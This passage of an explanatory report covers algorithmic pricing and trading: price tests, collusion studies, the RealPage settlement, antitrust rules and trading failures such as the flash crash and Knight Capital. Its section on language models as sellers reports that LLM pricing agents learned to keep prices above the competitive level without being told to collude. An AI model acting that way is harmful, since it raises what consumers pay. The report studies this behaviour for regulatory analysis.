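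Shoppers saw more than one price for 74% of the items. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the cost of a whole basket varied by about 7%. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Everyone saw the same $4.99 sale price for a bottle of ketchup, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59.

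These findings do not show that the prices were personalised. The researchers found no meaningful link between price and age, race, gender, income or previous use of Instacart, although a sample of 193 people across five shops could easily miss a weak one. Instacart objected that coverage of the test had confused A/B price tests with dynamic and "surveillance" pricing. It told the researchers that it assigned shoppers to price groups at random. Its testing software, Eversight, made small changes to the prices of a few products for each shopper and combined the results across many shops. Instacart advertised that this could raise a grocer's sales by 1% to 3%.

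The report estimates a difference of about $1,200 a year for a family of four by applying the 7% variation to a year's groceries. A family would pay that much more only if it always saw the highest basket price instead of the lowest. With random assignment, the difference over a year would probably be smaller, unless Instacart kept each family in the same group.

Fortune (2025) reported in December that Instacart had stopped offering item price tests. But Instacart had also told the researchers that makers of packaged goods might use behavioural data to decide who gets discounts. A discount offered only to people with a certain shopping history is effectively a personalised price.

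#### How little outsiders know

There is very little public evidence on how often firms personalise prices. According to a 2020 study cited in *Personalised Pricing* (2025), researchers knew little about the actual use of online price discrimination. *Personalised Pricing* also lists older cases, including Amazon's random price tests in 2000 and a 2012 *Wall Street Journal* investigation of websites that varied prices using information about their visitors.

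The US Federal Trade Commission ordered eight companies to provide information in 2024. According to Groundwork Collaborative, the agency's preliminary findings showed that specialist firms could use detailed individual data to set different prices, but the Trump administration shelved the investigation. This ability does not show that sellers commonly personalise prices.

Outside tests are hard to interpret because a customer normally sees only one price. Researchers need several people to check the price at the same moment to detect a difference, and many more people whose relevant characteristics are known to explain it. Even then, the difference may come from a random experiment, as on Instacart. A New York law requires many sellers to disclose when an algorithm has used personal data to set a price. This may help researchers decide where to look, but sellers don't have to say whether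 the data raised or lowered the price.

### A book for $23.7 million

Simple pricing rules can go badly wrong even when they use no personal data. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes how a colleague tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

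By watching the prices, Eisen worked out the rules behind them, which The Register (2011) quotes. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook changed its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

an increase of about 27%. If bordeebook had started at $100, its price would have reached $126.84 after one round and $160.89 after two, and it would have passed $23 million after 52.

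Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath could win a sale by being slightly cheaper. Eisen suspected that bordeebook did not have the book and planned to buy one if a customer ordered it, so it needed to charge more than its rival. But neither rule accounted for how many people would buy at the resulting price or set a maximum.

The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed and intervened, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2011). The prices of the two copies then fell to $106 and $135, as reported in The Daily Parker's *Amazon's $24m book* (2011). The second price is still 1.27 times the first, which suggests that bordeebook's rule was still running. A price limit set by either seller would have prevented the spiral. If profnath had capped its price at $200, bordeebook's would have stopped at about $254. Sellers' algorithms can also interact to keep prices high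 at less extreme levels, which raises the question of collusion.

### Who can override the price?

A person who disagrees with pricing software can replace the price or change the information it uses. HSMAI's *Sharpen Your Pricing Skills* (2025), a hotel trade body's training course, calls these output and input overrides. In its example, the software recommends $215 for a holiday weekend, but the manager remembers selling out at $249 the year before and enters $245. The course favours correcting the demand forecast instead, because the software can then learn from the correction.

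#### Airline analysts

At the airline studied by Hortaçsu and colleagues, one department decided where to fly and with how many seats, a second chose the menu of fares, and a third forecast demand. The software combined their decisions into prices. Analysts in the third department adjusted the forecasts every seven days, nearly always upward. As a result, the initial forecasts were too high for 93% of flights.

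A higher forecast makes the software hold more seats for late buyers. In the earlier example, if the analyst changes the forecast range from 0–9 late buyers to 0–11, the software holds six seats instead of five. A manager at the airline confirmed that analysts inflated forecasts deliberately. The software tended to sell too many seats cheaply, and the higher forecasts compensated for this.

The fares also looked wrong. The department that chose them didn't use the airline's own demand estimates, which showed that demand at the cheapest fare on the menu was inelastic 98% of the time. Yet in simulations, neither reducing the forecasting error nor removing the lowest fares raised revenue on its own. The errors partly offset one another, so an auditor who corrected only one could leave the airline worse off.

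Perfectly coordinating an airline's pricing decisions would not necessarily help passengers. In a simulation where the airline solved the whole pricing problem as one decision-maker, leisure travellers gained but business travellers lost, and total welfare was 11% lower than under the airline's actual methods.

#### Hotel managers

Hotel managers often have the final say over each price. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studied nine mostly family-run European hotels that received price recommendations from an outside company's software. The recommended price for a given room and date changed about once a week, but managers changed the actual price only about once every 35 days. When they did, they set exactly the recommended price in 84% of cases in the main sample and about two-thirds in the full data.

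Managers who entered their own price usually moved only part of the way toward the recommended one, changing the price by about 0.72% for each 1% change in the recommendation. Garcia and colleagues conclude that managers expected the software to exaggerate the changes it recommended, and estimate that it did so by about 20%. A company that knows managers are slow to act has a reason to recommend a €12 increase when €10 would be best, because a larger change is more likely to get their attention. The researchers inferred this exaggeration from a model of the managers' behaviour and could not inspect the software.

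By their estimate, the managers' decisions reduced losses from wrong prices by only 1% to 2% compared with never changing prices. Letting the software set every price would have reduced the losses by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel, mostly because it could react more often. The managers had useful knowledge that the software lacked, such as whether the chef was on leave, but they seldom spent the time needed to apply it.

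Some pricing companies offer software that changes prices freely within a set range but needs a person's approval to go outside it. If the fly book had started at $100, a range of $50 to $200 would have stopped bordeebook's third increase, which would have taken the price to $204. This protection depends on the person questioning unusual prices, which the hotel managers tended not to do. When they changed a price after the recommendation had moved by more than 10%, they chose the exact price recommended 95% of the time.

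## Can pricing algorithms raise prices without an agreement, and who is liable?

In simulated markets, pricing algorithms have learned to charge well above the competitive level without communicating with each other. US antitrust law generally doesn't hold anyone liable for this, because it prohibits agreements between competitors, not high prices that each firm sets on its own. Firms that give private data to a shared software supplier face more legal risk. The US government sued RealPage, which recommends rents to competing landlords, over such an arrangement. The two sides settled in November 2025, and a judge approved the settlement in May 2026.

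### Competitive and monopoly prices

Suppose two shops sell similar products that cost them £10 a unit. A shop that charges p pounds while its rival charges r pounds sells 100 − 2p + r units a day. In the competitive outcome, each shop sets its most profitable price given the other's, and both charge £40 and earn £1,800 a day. If one owner ran both shops, it would charge £55 in each and earn £2,025 a day per shop.

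Two separate owners would find it hard to keep their prices at £55. If one shop cuts its price to £43.75 while its rival still charges £55, it earns £2,278 that day. The rival can discourage this by cutting its price in response, so that the first shop loses more over the following days than it gained. Keeping prices high in this way without an agreement is called tacit collusion.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether software could learn to do this. They measured the result as

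profit gain = (learned profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Profit gain runs from 0% at the competitive outcome to 100% at the monopoly outcome. If the two shops each earned £1,991 a day, each would have £191 of the possible extra £225, a profit gain of 85%. They would be charging about £49, 23% above the competitive price.

### How the simulated sellers learned

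Each seller used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. The actions were 15 possible prices, and the situation was the pair of prices the two sellers had charged in the previous period. With 225 possible pairs, each table had 3,375 entries. After every sale period, the program updated one entry:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit now + δ × best entry in the next situation)

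The learning rate, α, sets how fast new experience replaces old, and the discount factor, δ, sets how much future profit counts. Suppose α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. If the old entry for a price is 4.00, the seller has just earned 0.30 at that price, and the best entry in the next situation is 4.20, then the new entry is 0.85 × 4.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 4.20), or about 4.04. The program becomes slightly more likely to repeat that price in the same situation.

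The program also has to try prices that look worse, to test whether they are. It set a price at random with a probability that shrank over time. In the experiment the researchers examined most closely, this probability was 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million.

The objective function was the seller's own profit over time. The researchers didn't instruct the programs to cooperate, give them a way to communicate or tell them anything about demand.

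The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% throughout, and 85% in the main experiment. Prices were nearly always above the competitive level but seldom reached the monopoly level.

High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly, so the researchers also made collusion unprofitable. When they reduced the discount factor to 0.35, so that sellers cared little about later punishment, the profit gain fell to 16%. Rounding could have produced a gain of up to 12%, because the 15 permitted prices did not include the exact competitive one. Sellers that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish anyone, also priced almost competitively.

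### The forced price cut

Once prices had settled, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single period to the level that would earn it the most in that period. The other seller lowered its price in the next period, and the two gradually returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the other seller typically dropped to about 1.54. The cut left the first seller worse off in more than 95% of cases, reducing the present value of its profits by 3% to 4% on average.

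In the shop example, a shop that cut its price from about £49 to £42.30 would earn an extra £95 on the first day. If both shops then charged £43 for a day, the shop that made the cut would earn £110 less than usual.

After a small forced price cut, both simulated sellers lowered their prices below the cut price before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues consider this strong evidence of punishment, because prices that were drifting back to their usual level would not be expected to fall further first.

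### Does it take too long?

At mid-range settings, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle. A shop that changed its price every five minutes would take about eight years to go through that many periods, and its products, customers and competitors would all have changed by then.

The researchers point out that profits start to rise much earlier, and that firms can train software in a simulation before using it. This helps only partly. When the researchers paired each trained seller with a new opponent, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, because the sellers had learned to coordinate with a particular rival. The sellers then recovered most of the gain in less than a tenth of the original training time.

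*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains part of the delay in learning to collude. While a rival is still setting prices at random, it cannot reward an algorithm for keeping its price high or punish it for cutting, so there is no collusive strategy to learn. The same paper finds that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive pricing much faster than Q-learning, though only in some runs.

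### Is the market too simple?

The main experiment had two identical sellers and unchanging demand. Making it more realistic reduced collusion but did not remove it:

| Change to the market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller with a quarter of the other's costs | 71% |
| Large random changes in demand | 70% |
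| A seller that enters and leaves at random | Under 60% |

The result for four sellers is striking because people in laboratory experiments seldom collude in groups that large, although some later experiments found otherwise. In the last case, punishments were mild and cheating was often profitable. Calvano and colleagues made most of these changes one at a time, but a real market would combine many of them. They also did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs that its rival cannot see. The rival would then have to guess whether a price cut was meant to take its customers or was a response to cheaper supplies.

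### Collusion or a mistake?

A more serious dispute is about why the prices stay high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the high prices and the response to a forced cut. They then repeated the test with learning switched off and found that the return to high prices doesn't by itself show that punishment is responsible. They conclude that the punishment deters only a cut that no profit-maximising seller would choose. Better cuts would be profitable, but the programs never try them.

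The original results do not fully rule this out. In about half the simulations, at least one seller could have done better against its rival's final strategy, although the average loss was only 0.2%. In a separate paper, *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reaffirm that programs learn genuine collusion when they experiment at random. They say that critics had studied programs that explore in a different, mechanical way.

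Sellers can reach high prices by mistake. Suppose the two shops always change their prices together, and each estimates demand from its own sales while ignoring its rival. Each sees sales of 100 − p, because its rival's price rises whenever its own does. Customers therefore appear only half as sensitive to price as they are, and each shop's software recommends £55, the monopoly price. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) identifies conditions under which such errors raise prices, and finds that this can happen even if the firms' algorithms aren't exactly synchronised.

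Incomplete feedback can also cause pricing errors. A shop that charges £49 learns what it earned at that price, but not what it would have earned at £43. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulation in which sellers priced competitively when they could see the results of every possible price, but charged more when they saw only the results of the price they had chosen and misinterpreted them.

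Customers pay the same whether algorithms keep prices high by punishing price cuts or by mistake, but the distinction affects what regulators should do. A firm that overcharges by mistake has a reason to buy better software and cut its prices, whereas one that expects retaliation does not. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, a forced price cut is a poor test of a suspect algorithm.

### Language models as sellers

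Language models can set prices without a long period of trial and error because they have already learned from large amounts of text and can follow instructions in ordinary language. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that sellers using these models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. This considerably weakens the objection that algorithms would take too long to learn to charge such prices.

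Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the instructions greatly affected prices. The researchers analysed the models' behaviour and found that concern about starting a price war was one cause. They found similar results in auctions. A manager could therefore write an instruction with no thought of collusion and still get higher prices, and a court might find no intent to collude in the instruction.

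*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) considers how to prevent collusion, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies markets in which sellers use different models. Studying such markets matters because most earlier research gave every seller the same kind of program, and two copies of one program may coordinate unusually easily. Most studies also have only two sellers, and both economic theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion gets harder as more firms compete.

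### Petrol stations and online shops

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where Assad and colleagues studied petrol stations that adopted pricing software. In places with two competing stations, margins rose only after both had adopted it, according to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, a single adopter should have gained too. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* adds that margins increased gradually, and cites an estimate that collusion took a couple of years to develop. That delay is consistent with software that has to learn, although people running petrol stations have taken about as long to coordinate.

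The researchers could not observe which stations had bought software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. They also could not tell from margins what the programs were doing. Separate programs might have learned to avoid undercutting each other, or competing stations might have bought the same product from one supplier.

Pricing software can also raise prices when only one seller has it. Brown and MacKay found that when some firms adopt faster pricing technology than others, all sellers' prices rise. A slow seller gains little by cutting its price if a faster rival can match the cut within minutes, so it may not make the cut. Musolff found price changes on Amazon that were consistent with tacit collusion.

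### A shared supplier of rent prices

Landlords who used RealPage's software supplied their data to the same company, which collected it every night, so they did not have to learn about their competitors by trial and error. According to the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the private data included the rent each tenant paid after discounts, the date each lease ended, and the number of people who had visited or applied. The software used this information to predict demand and recommend rents for competing buildings.

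Suppose a landlord has ten empty flats and is considering offering a free month's rent to fill them. Public advertisements show the rents the landlord across the road is asking, but not whether that landlord is offering unadvertised discounts or has many leases about to end. Private data can show that the neighbour's building is nearly full and that the neighbour has no reason to cut rents. The first landlord then has less reason to offer the free month.

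The government sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers to the suit in January 2025. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) alleges that the landlords unlawfully shared sensitive information through RealPage, and that by using its software they agreed with the company to align their pricing. The second allegation does not require landlords to have spoken to one another. Each had a contract with RealPage and understood that its competitors were using the same product.

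Landlords could reject a recommendation, but the complaint alleged that RealPage made this difficult and slow, and encouraged them to turn on a feature called Auto Accept. This feature put a recommended rent into effect without further approval if it fell within certain limits, so landlords who used it no longer reviewed most rents.

North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom flats in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham metropolitan areas, according to WSOC-TV. Even a landlord who didn't use the software might then charge more, because many of its competitors had raised their rents.

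### What RealPage agreed to

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets different rules for the data RealPage uses to recommend rents and the data it uses to train its models. When the software recommends a rent, it may not use private data from buildings with other owners. RealPage may train the models behind those recommendations on such data only if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from current leases. The models may not distinguish between areas smaller than a state. For a new building with no records of its own, the software may use data from outside the building's metropolitan area for the first two years, but only if the owner has no comparable building.

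The settlement also changes the product. RealPage can keep Auto Accept, but each customer must set its own limits, including the largest permitted increase and decrease. Any limit the software places on how far a recommendation can move from the previous day's must be the same for increases and decreases. RealPage may not discourage customers from overriding a recommendation, reward them for accepting one, or give its staff incentives to persuade them to accept. It also may not reduce the target number of leases, which prevents the software from recommending higher rents based on leaving more flats empty.

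The government chooses a monitor, subject to the court's approval, and RealPage pays for it. The monitor serves for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months. It can inspect the software's code, question employees and examine how RealPage trains its models. Its annual reports go to the government and generally stay confidential. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. The judgment imposes no fine and includes no admission of wrongdoing.

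A North Carolina judge approved the Justice Department's antitrust settlement with RealPage in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. North Carolina's own case against RealPage continued.

The landlords have settled separately. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 flats, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News. Pinnacle, another large manager, agreed in September 2026 to stricter data terms than RealPage's. It may use an outside pricing product only if the product is trained solely on Pinnacle's own data, which rules out models trained in the way RealPage's judgment still allows.

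Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords, and a federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth almost $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements compensate renters for rent they have already paid, whereas the government's judgment changes how RealPage's software works.

### Is the settlement too weak?

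The American Antitrust Institute, a non-profit organisation that favours stronger enforcement, identifies three main weaknesses.

A landlord can still enter data about its competitors into the software by hand, and RealPage can use it when recommending that landlord's rents. In a town with only a few large landlords, one could gather its rivals' plans and type them in. The judgment forbids RealPage from training its models on this data, contrary to what the institute says, and from passing one landlord's entries to another. The gap is therefore narrower than the institute suggests, although the monitor would have to notice landlords sharing information outside the software.

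The second weakness is the ambiguous definition of "a Subject Property". The judgment restricts data from buildings that have a different owner from a Subject Property, which it defines as a property that receives recommendations. If the term refers to one building at a time, RealPage must ignore every other owner's private data when pricing that building. If it refers to all of RealPage's customers' buildings together, the restriction covers only buildings outside that group, and customers could keep benefiting from each other's current data. The American Antitrust Institute considers the first reading more likely but warns that RealPage has an incentive to adopt the second.

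Its third objection would apply even if RealPage used no private data. RealPage could recommend that every landlord in a city raise rents by 20%. Each landlord, expecting competitors to receive similar advice, could safely raise rents by 10%. Every landlord would then have overridden the software, but rents would still have gone up, so the overrides would not help renters much.

The government received eight public comments and continued to support the settlement (Justice Department, *Response to Public Comments*, 2026). *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the government told the court the deal fully resolved the problem. The institute had asked the government to watch whether rents in the affected cities actually fell to a competitive level. That would be a better test than compliance with the data rules alone. The judgment lets the government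 reopen the case within five years if the settlement proves inadequate.

### Is it too strict?

Limits on data also make it harder for owners to set rents well. The owner of a building with 50 flats on one-year leases signs about one lease a week, which is little evidence of how local renters respond to price. A model that can distinguish between states but not cities will not help much. The owner may set rents too high and leave flats empty, or too low and lose income.

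*The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) argues more broadly against strict rules, on the grounds that programs which adapt to a market inevitably exchange information, because each one's prices reveal something about what it has learned. A ban on all such exchange would therefore ban useful learning too. This is a good argument against prohibiting software that monitors public prices, but a much less persuasive defence of RealPage, whose customers supplied unpublished rents and lease dates by contract.

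### Why antitrust law fits independent learning badly

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road may legally watch and match each other's prices, but their managers break the law if they agree on a price by telephone, even if they put nothing in writing.

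The simulated Q-learning sellers resemble the petrol stations that watch and match each other's prices. They had no contract, exchanged no messages and received no instruction to cooperate. A search of the firms' records would find two programs designed to maximise profit, which is lawful. RealPage's settlement would not affect such sellers, because they need to see only each other's prices, which shops and petrol stations display publicly.

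Expanding the law to cover all high prices would also catch prices that are high because a product is popular or costs have risen. Courts have traditionally tolerated tacit collusion, partly because they thought people seldom achieved it and partly because they could not order a firm to set prices as though it had no competitors.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a firm's pricing algorithm and test it in a simulated version of its market, which they could never do with a manager. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* proposes a definition of non-collusion that does not depend on finding an agreement. The definition is based on regret, the difference between what a seller earned and what it could have earned by pricing differently. If a shop and its rival both charged £55, and the shop earned £2,025 a day when another price would have earned it £2,278,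 its regret would be £253 a day. Persistent regret on that scale suggests that the algorithm is either bad or collusive, but the test cannot easily distinguish between the two. A regulator would also need a reliable estimate of demand to apply the test.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, changes the state's antitrust law. It applies to a "common pricing algorithm", which is a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, public or private, to influence prices or other commercial terms. The law forbids anyone to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or to coerce someone into adopting its recommended price.

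AB 325 also makes a lawsuit easier to start. The complaint must make an agreement plausible, but it does not have to include facts tending to rule out the possibility that the firms acted independently. This matters because the company usually holds the evidence about how the software works, and a claimant cannot demand it if the court dismisses the case at the outset.

The law therefore mainly covers competitors that share a supplier. Two shops that develop separate programs have no common algorithm, even if both programs learn to charge £49. If the shops buy the same product and it monitors competitors' prices, they may well have one, but a claimant must still show an agreement or coercion. In that case, both the supplier and its customers could be liable, because the law covers distributing an algorithm as well as using one.

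### Personalised prices

A firm can personalise prices without help from competitors, so the legal questions are mostly about consumer protection, as with the New York disclosure law described earlier.

In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned businesses that changing prices based on a customer's data could break consumer law, according to CBS News' *FTC says "personalized pricing" based on consumer data could violate the law*. The agency said it currently lacked the power to ban the practice but would act against companies that failed to meet its disclosure requirements, according to TechSpot's *The FTC is cracking down on companies*.

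On 28 October, the FTC opened an inquiry into personalised prices and pay (FTC, 2026). It sent orders to JetBlue, Delta, United, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target (Smalley, 2026). The companies must explain how they use personal data to set individual prices. Those that employ gig workers must also describe the data, tools and procedures they use to adjust each worker's pay. The agency can ask a federal court to enforce the orders.

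These orders require information but do not prohibit anything. They could answer questions that outside tests cannot, because a company's records show which data influenced a price. The Instacart test, for example, found different prices for the same eggs but did not establish why they differed.

A ban on using personal data would help some customers and hurt others. In the earlier example of a single shop, it would end both the £40 price for the keenest customers and the £20 discount that brought in more buyers. Disclosure would leave both in place and let customers decide whether to shop elsewhere.

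### What the rules limit

| Rule | Objective | Data | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage judgment | May not reduce the target number of leases | Restricts competitors' private data | Customers set limits for Auto Accept and can override |
| AB 325 | No limit | Covers shared algorithms that use competitors' data | No approval required, but bans coercion |
| New York disclosure law | No limit | Permits personal data if the seller discloses its use | No limit |
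| FTC orders of October 2026 | No limit | Companies must report what they use | No limit |

None of these rules forbids software from maximising revenue or profit. The RealPage judgment comes closest to changing the objective, because its rule on leases closes off one way of increasing revenue. A direct limit would be hard to write. If a law capped prices at the competitive level, somebody would have to calculate that level for every flat or product and recalculate it as demand changed.

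Rules that limit which data a pricing program may use are easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a rival's lease records enter a calculation. They work best where the harm depends on data that firms would otherwise keep private, as the government alleged against RealPage. They do little to stop separate programs from raising prices by learning from public prices.

Requiring a person to approve each price would probably add little protection on its own. The hotel managers described earlier usually accepted the exact price their software recommended, and even a careful manager can't easily recognise a collusive price. In the two-shop example, a manager asked to approve £49 would see a profitable price close to the rival's, and nothing to show that effective competition would have lowered it to £40.

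## What does a trading algorithm optimise, and what stops it when it goes wrong?

A trading algorithm usually maximises the money its owner makes or saves, less a penalty for risk. That objective does not account for faulty code, a mistyped order or losses to others in the market. Regulators in the EU, the UK and the US therefore require firms to set limits on their automated trading. In two of the three failures described below, an adequate limit would have stopped the trading almost at once.

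### Selling a large holding

A fund that sells a large holding all at once pushes the price down against itself. If it spreads the sale over several hours, it gets a better price on average, but the market may fall before it finishes. Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss, in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (2000), turned this choice into a quantity to minimise:

E[C] + λ × Var[C]

C, the cost of selling, is the value of the holding at the starting price minus the cash the fund receives. E[C] is the expected cost, and Var[C] is the variance of the cost, which measures how far the cost might differ from what is expected. λ (lambda) is the fund's risk aversion, or how much extra expected cost it would accept to remove one unit of variance.

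Suppose a fund holds 100,000 shares priced at £10. It can sell some now and the rest in an hour. Each sale lowers the price the fund receives by 1p for every 10,000 shares sold, but the effect wears off before the next sale. The change in the market price over the hour has a standard deviation of 10p. The fund sets λ at 0.0002.

| Sold now | Sold in an hour | Expected cost | Standard deviation of cost | E[C] + λ × Var[C] |
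|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | £10,000 | £0 | 10,000 |
| 75,000 | 25,000 | £6,250 | £2,500 | 7,500 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 | 10,000 |

Splitting the sale equally has the lowest expected cost, but selling three-quarters now gets the best score. In this example, the best fraction to hold back is

η / (2η + λσ²)

where η (eta) is the fall in price for each share sold, here £0.000001, and σ² (sigma squared) is the variance of the price over the hour. If the standard deviation doubles to 20p, the fraction falls from a quarter to a tenth, so the fund sells faster in a volatile market. But if buyers also become scarce, and each share sold lowers the price four times as much, the best fraction returns to a quarter. The algorithm therefore needs a good estimate of how many shares the market can absorb.

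### Quoting prices as a market maker

A market maker offers to buy and sell the same share, and earns the spread between its two prices. Its main risk is that it buys many shares from people who want to sell, and the price then falls. In *High-frequency Trading in a Limit Order Book* (2008), Marco Avellaneda and Sasha Stoikov assume that the firm maximises

E[−exp(−γW)]

where W is the firm's wealth at the end of the day, exp is the exponential function and γ (gamma) is the firm's risk aversion. This function counts a loss of £100 as worse than a gain of £100 is good. If W follows a normal distribution, maximising it is the same as maximising expected wealth minus γ/2 times the variance, so the objective is close to Almgren and Chriss's.

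The model gives the market maker an inventory-adjusted price:

r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

Here s is the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices in the market, and q is the number of shares the firm holds. The variance of the price over a full day is σ², and T − t is the fraction of the day remaining.

Suppose the midpoint is £100, the firm holds 10 shares, γ is 0.01, σ² is 4 and half the day remains. The risk penalty on the holding is (γ/2) × q² × σ² × (T − t), or £1.00. Buying an eleventh share would raise the penalty to £1.21, so that share is worth 21p less than the midpoint to this firm. Selling one share instead would reduce the penalty to 81p, a saving of 19p. The adjusted price is below the midpoint by the average of these two changes, 20p, which makes it £99.80.

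The firm then centres its two quotes on £99.80. With a spread of 22p, it offers to buy at £99.69 and sell at £99.91. Its selling price is now below the market midpoint, which attracts buyers and reduces its holding. A firm that had sold shares it didn't own would have a negative q and would raise its quotes to attract sellers.

The adjustment grows with the square of volatility. If the standard deviation of the price doubles from £2 to £4, the discount on a holding of 10 shares rises from 20p to 80p. Market makers that follow such a rule become much less willing to hold shares when prices are moving violently, which is often when other people most want to sell.

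### The 2010 flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff from two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) gives one selling algorithm a prominent role in its account of the crash.

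At 2:32 p.m., an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall in the market. The contracts' price followed the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company had set its algorithm to target sales equal to 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, with no price limit or minimum time for the sale. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier one of similar size, which combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, had taken more than five hours.

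High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon tried to sell them. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute and the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If one firm then sells 5,000 contracts to another and buys them back, the two trades add 10,000 to the volume, and the algorithm doubles its sales to 1,800 even though no new investor wants to buy. Volume had served as a proxy for the market's ability to absorb a sale, but it became unreliable in a panic.

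The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. The price then stabilised and began to recover. By then, people had made thousands of trades in individual companies' shares at absurd prices, some as low as a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

People still disagree about how much this sale contributed. The exchange's owner replied that the sale made up a small part of the day's trading. US prosecutors later blamed Navinder Sarao, a British trader, for adding to the fall with large orders he meant to cancel; he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. However much the sale contributed, its selling rule had no way to respond to a collapsing price, such as an instruction to pause if the price fell 2% below its starting level.

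### Knight Capital's faulty update

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to an update that a technician failed to copy to one of eight servers.

The servers ran a router, software that divides a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sends those to exchanges. Knight meant the update to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg from sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the code and didn't retest Power Peg. The new software reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on.

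When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it could not detect that the customer already had the shares. The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 companies. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning.

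From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on this warning before trading began at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

Staff also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. They tried to diagnose the problem while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so even a clumsy shutdown in the first five minutes would probably have prevented most of Knight's losses.

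An automatic limit could have stopped the orders sooner. The unwanted positions accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. Its monitoring screen showed the position but not the limit, so whoever was watching had to remember the limit. The SEC pointed out that a second technician checking the update could have prevented the episode.

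### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit of the index was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader did check the size, but a data feed had failed, and the software had substituted −1 for the missing price. The field the trader looked at therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

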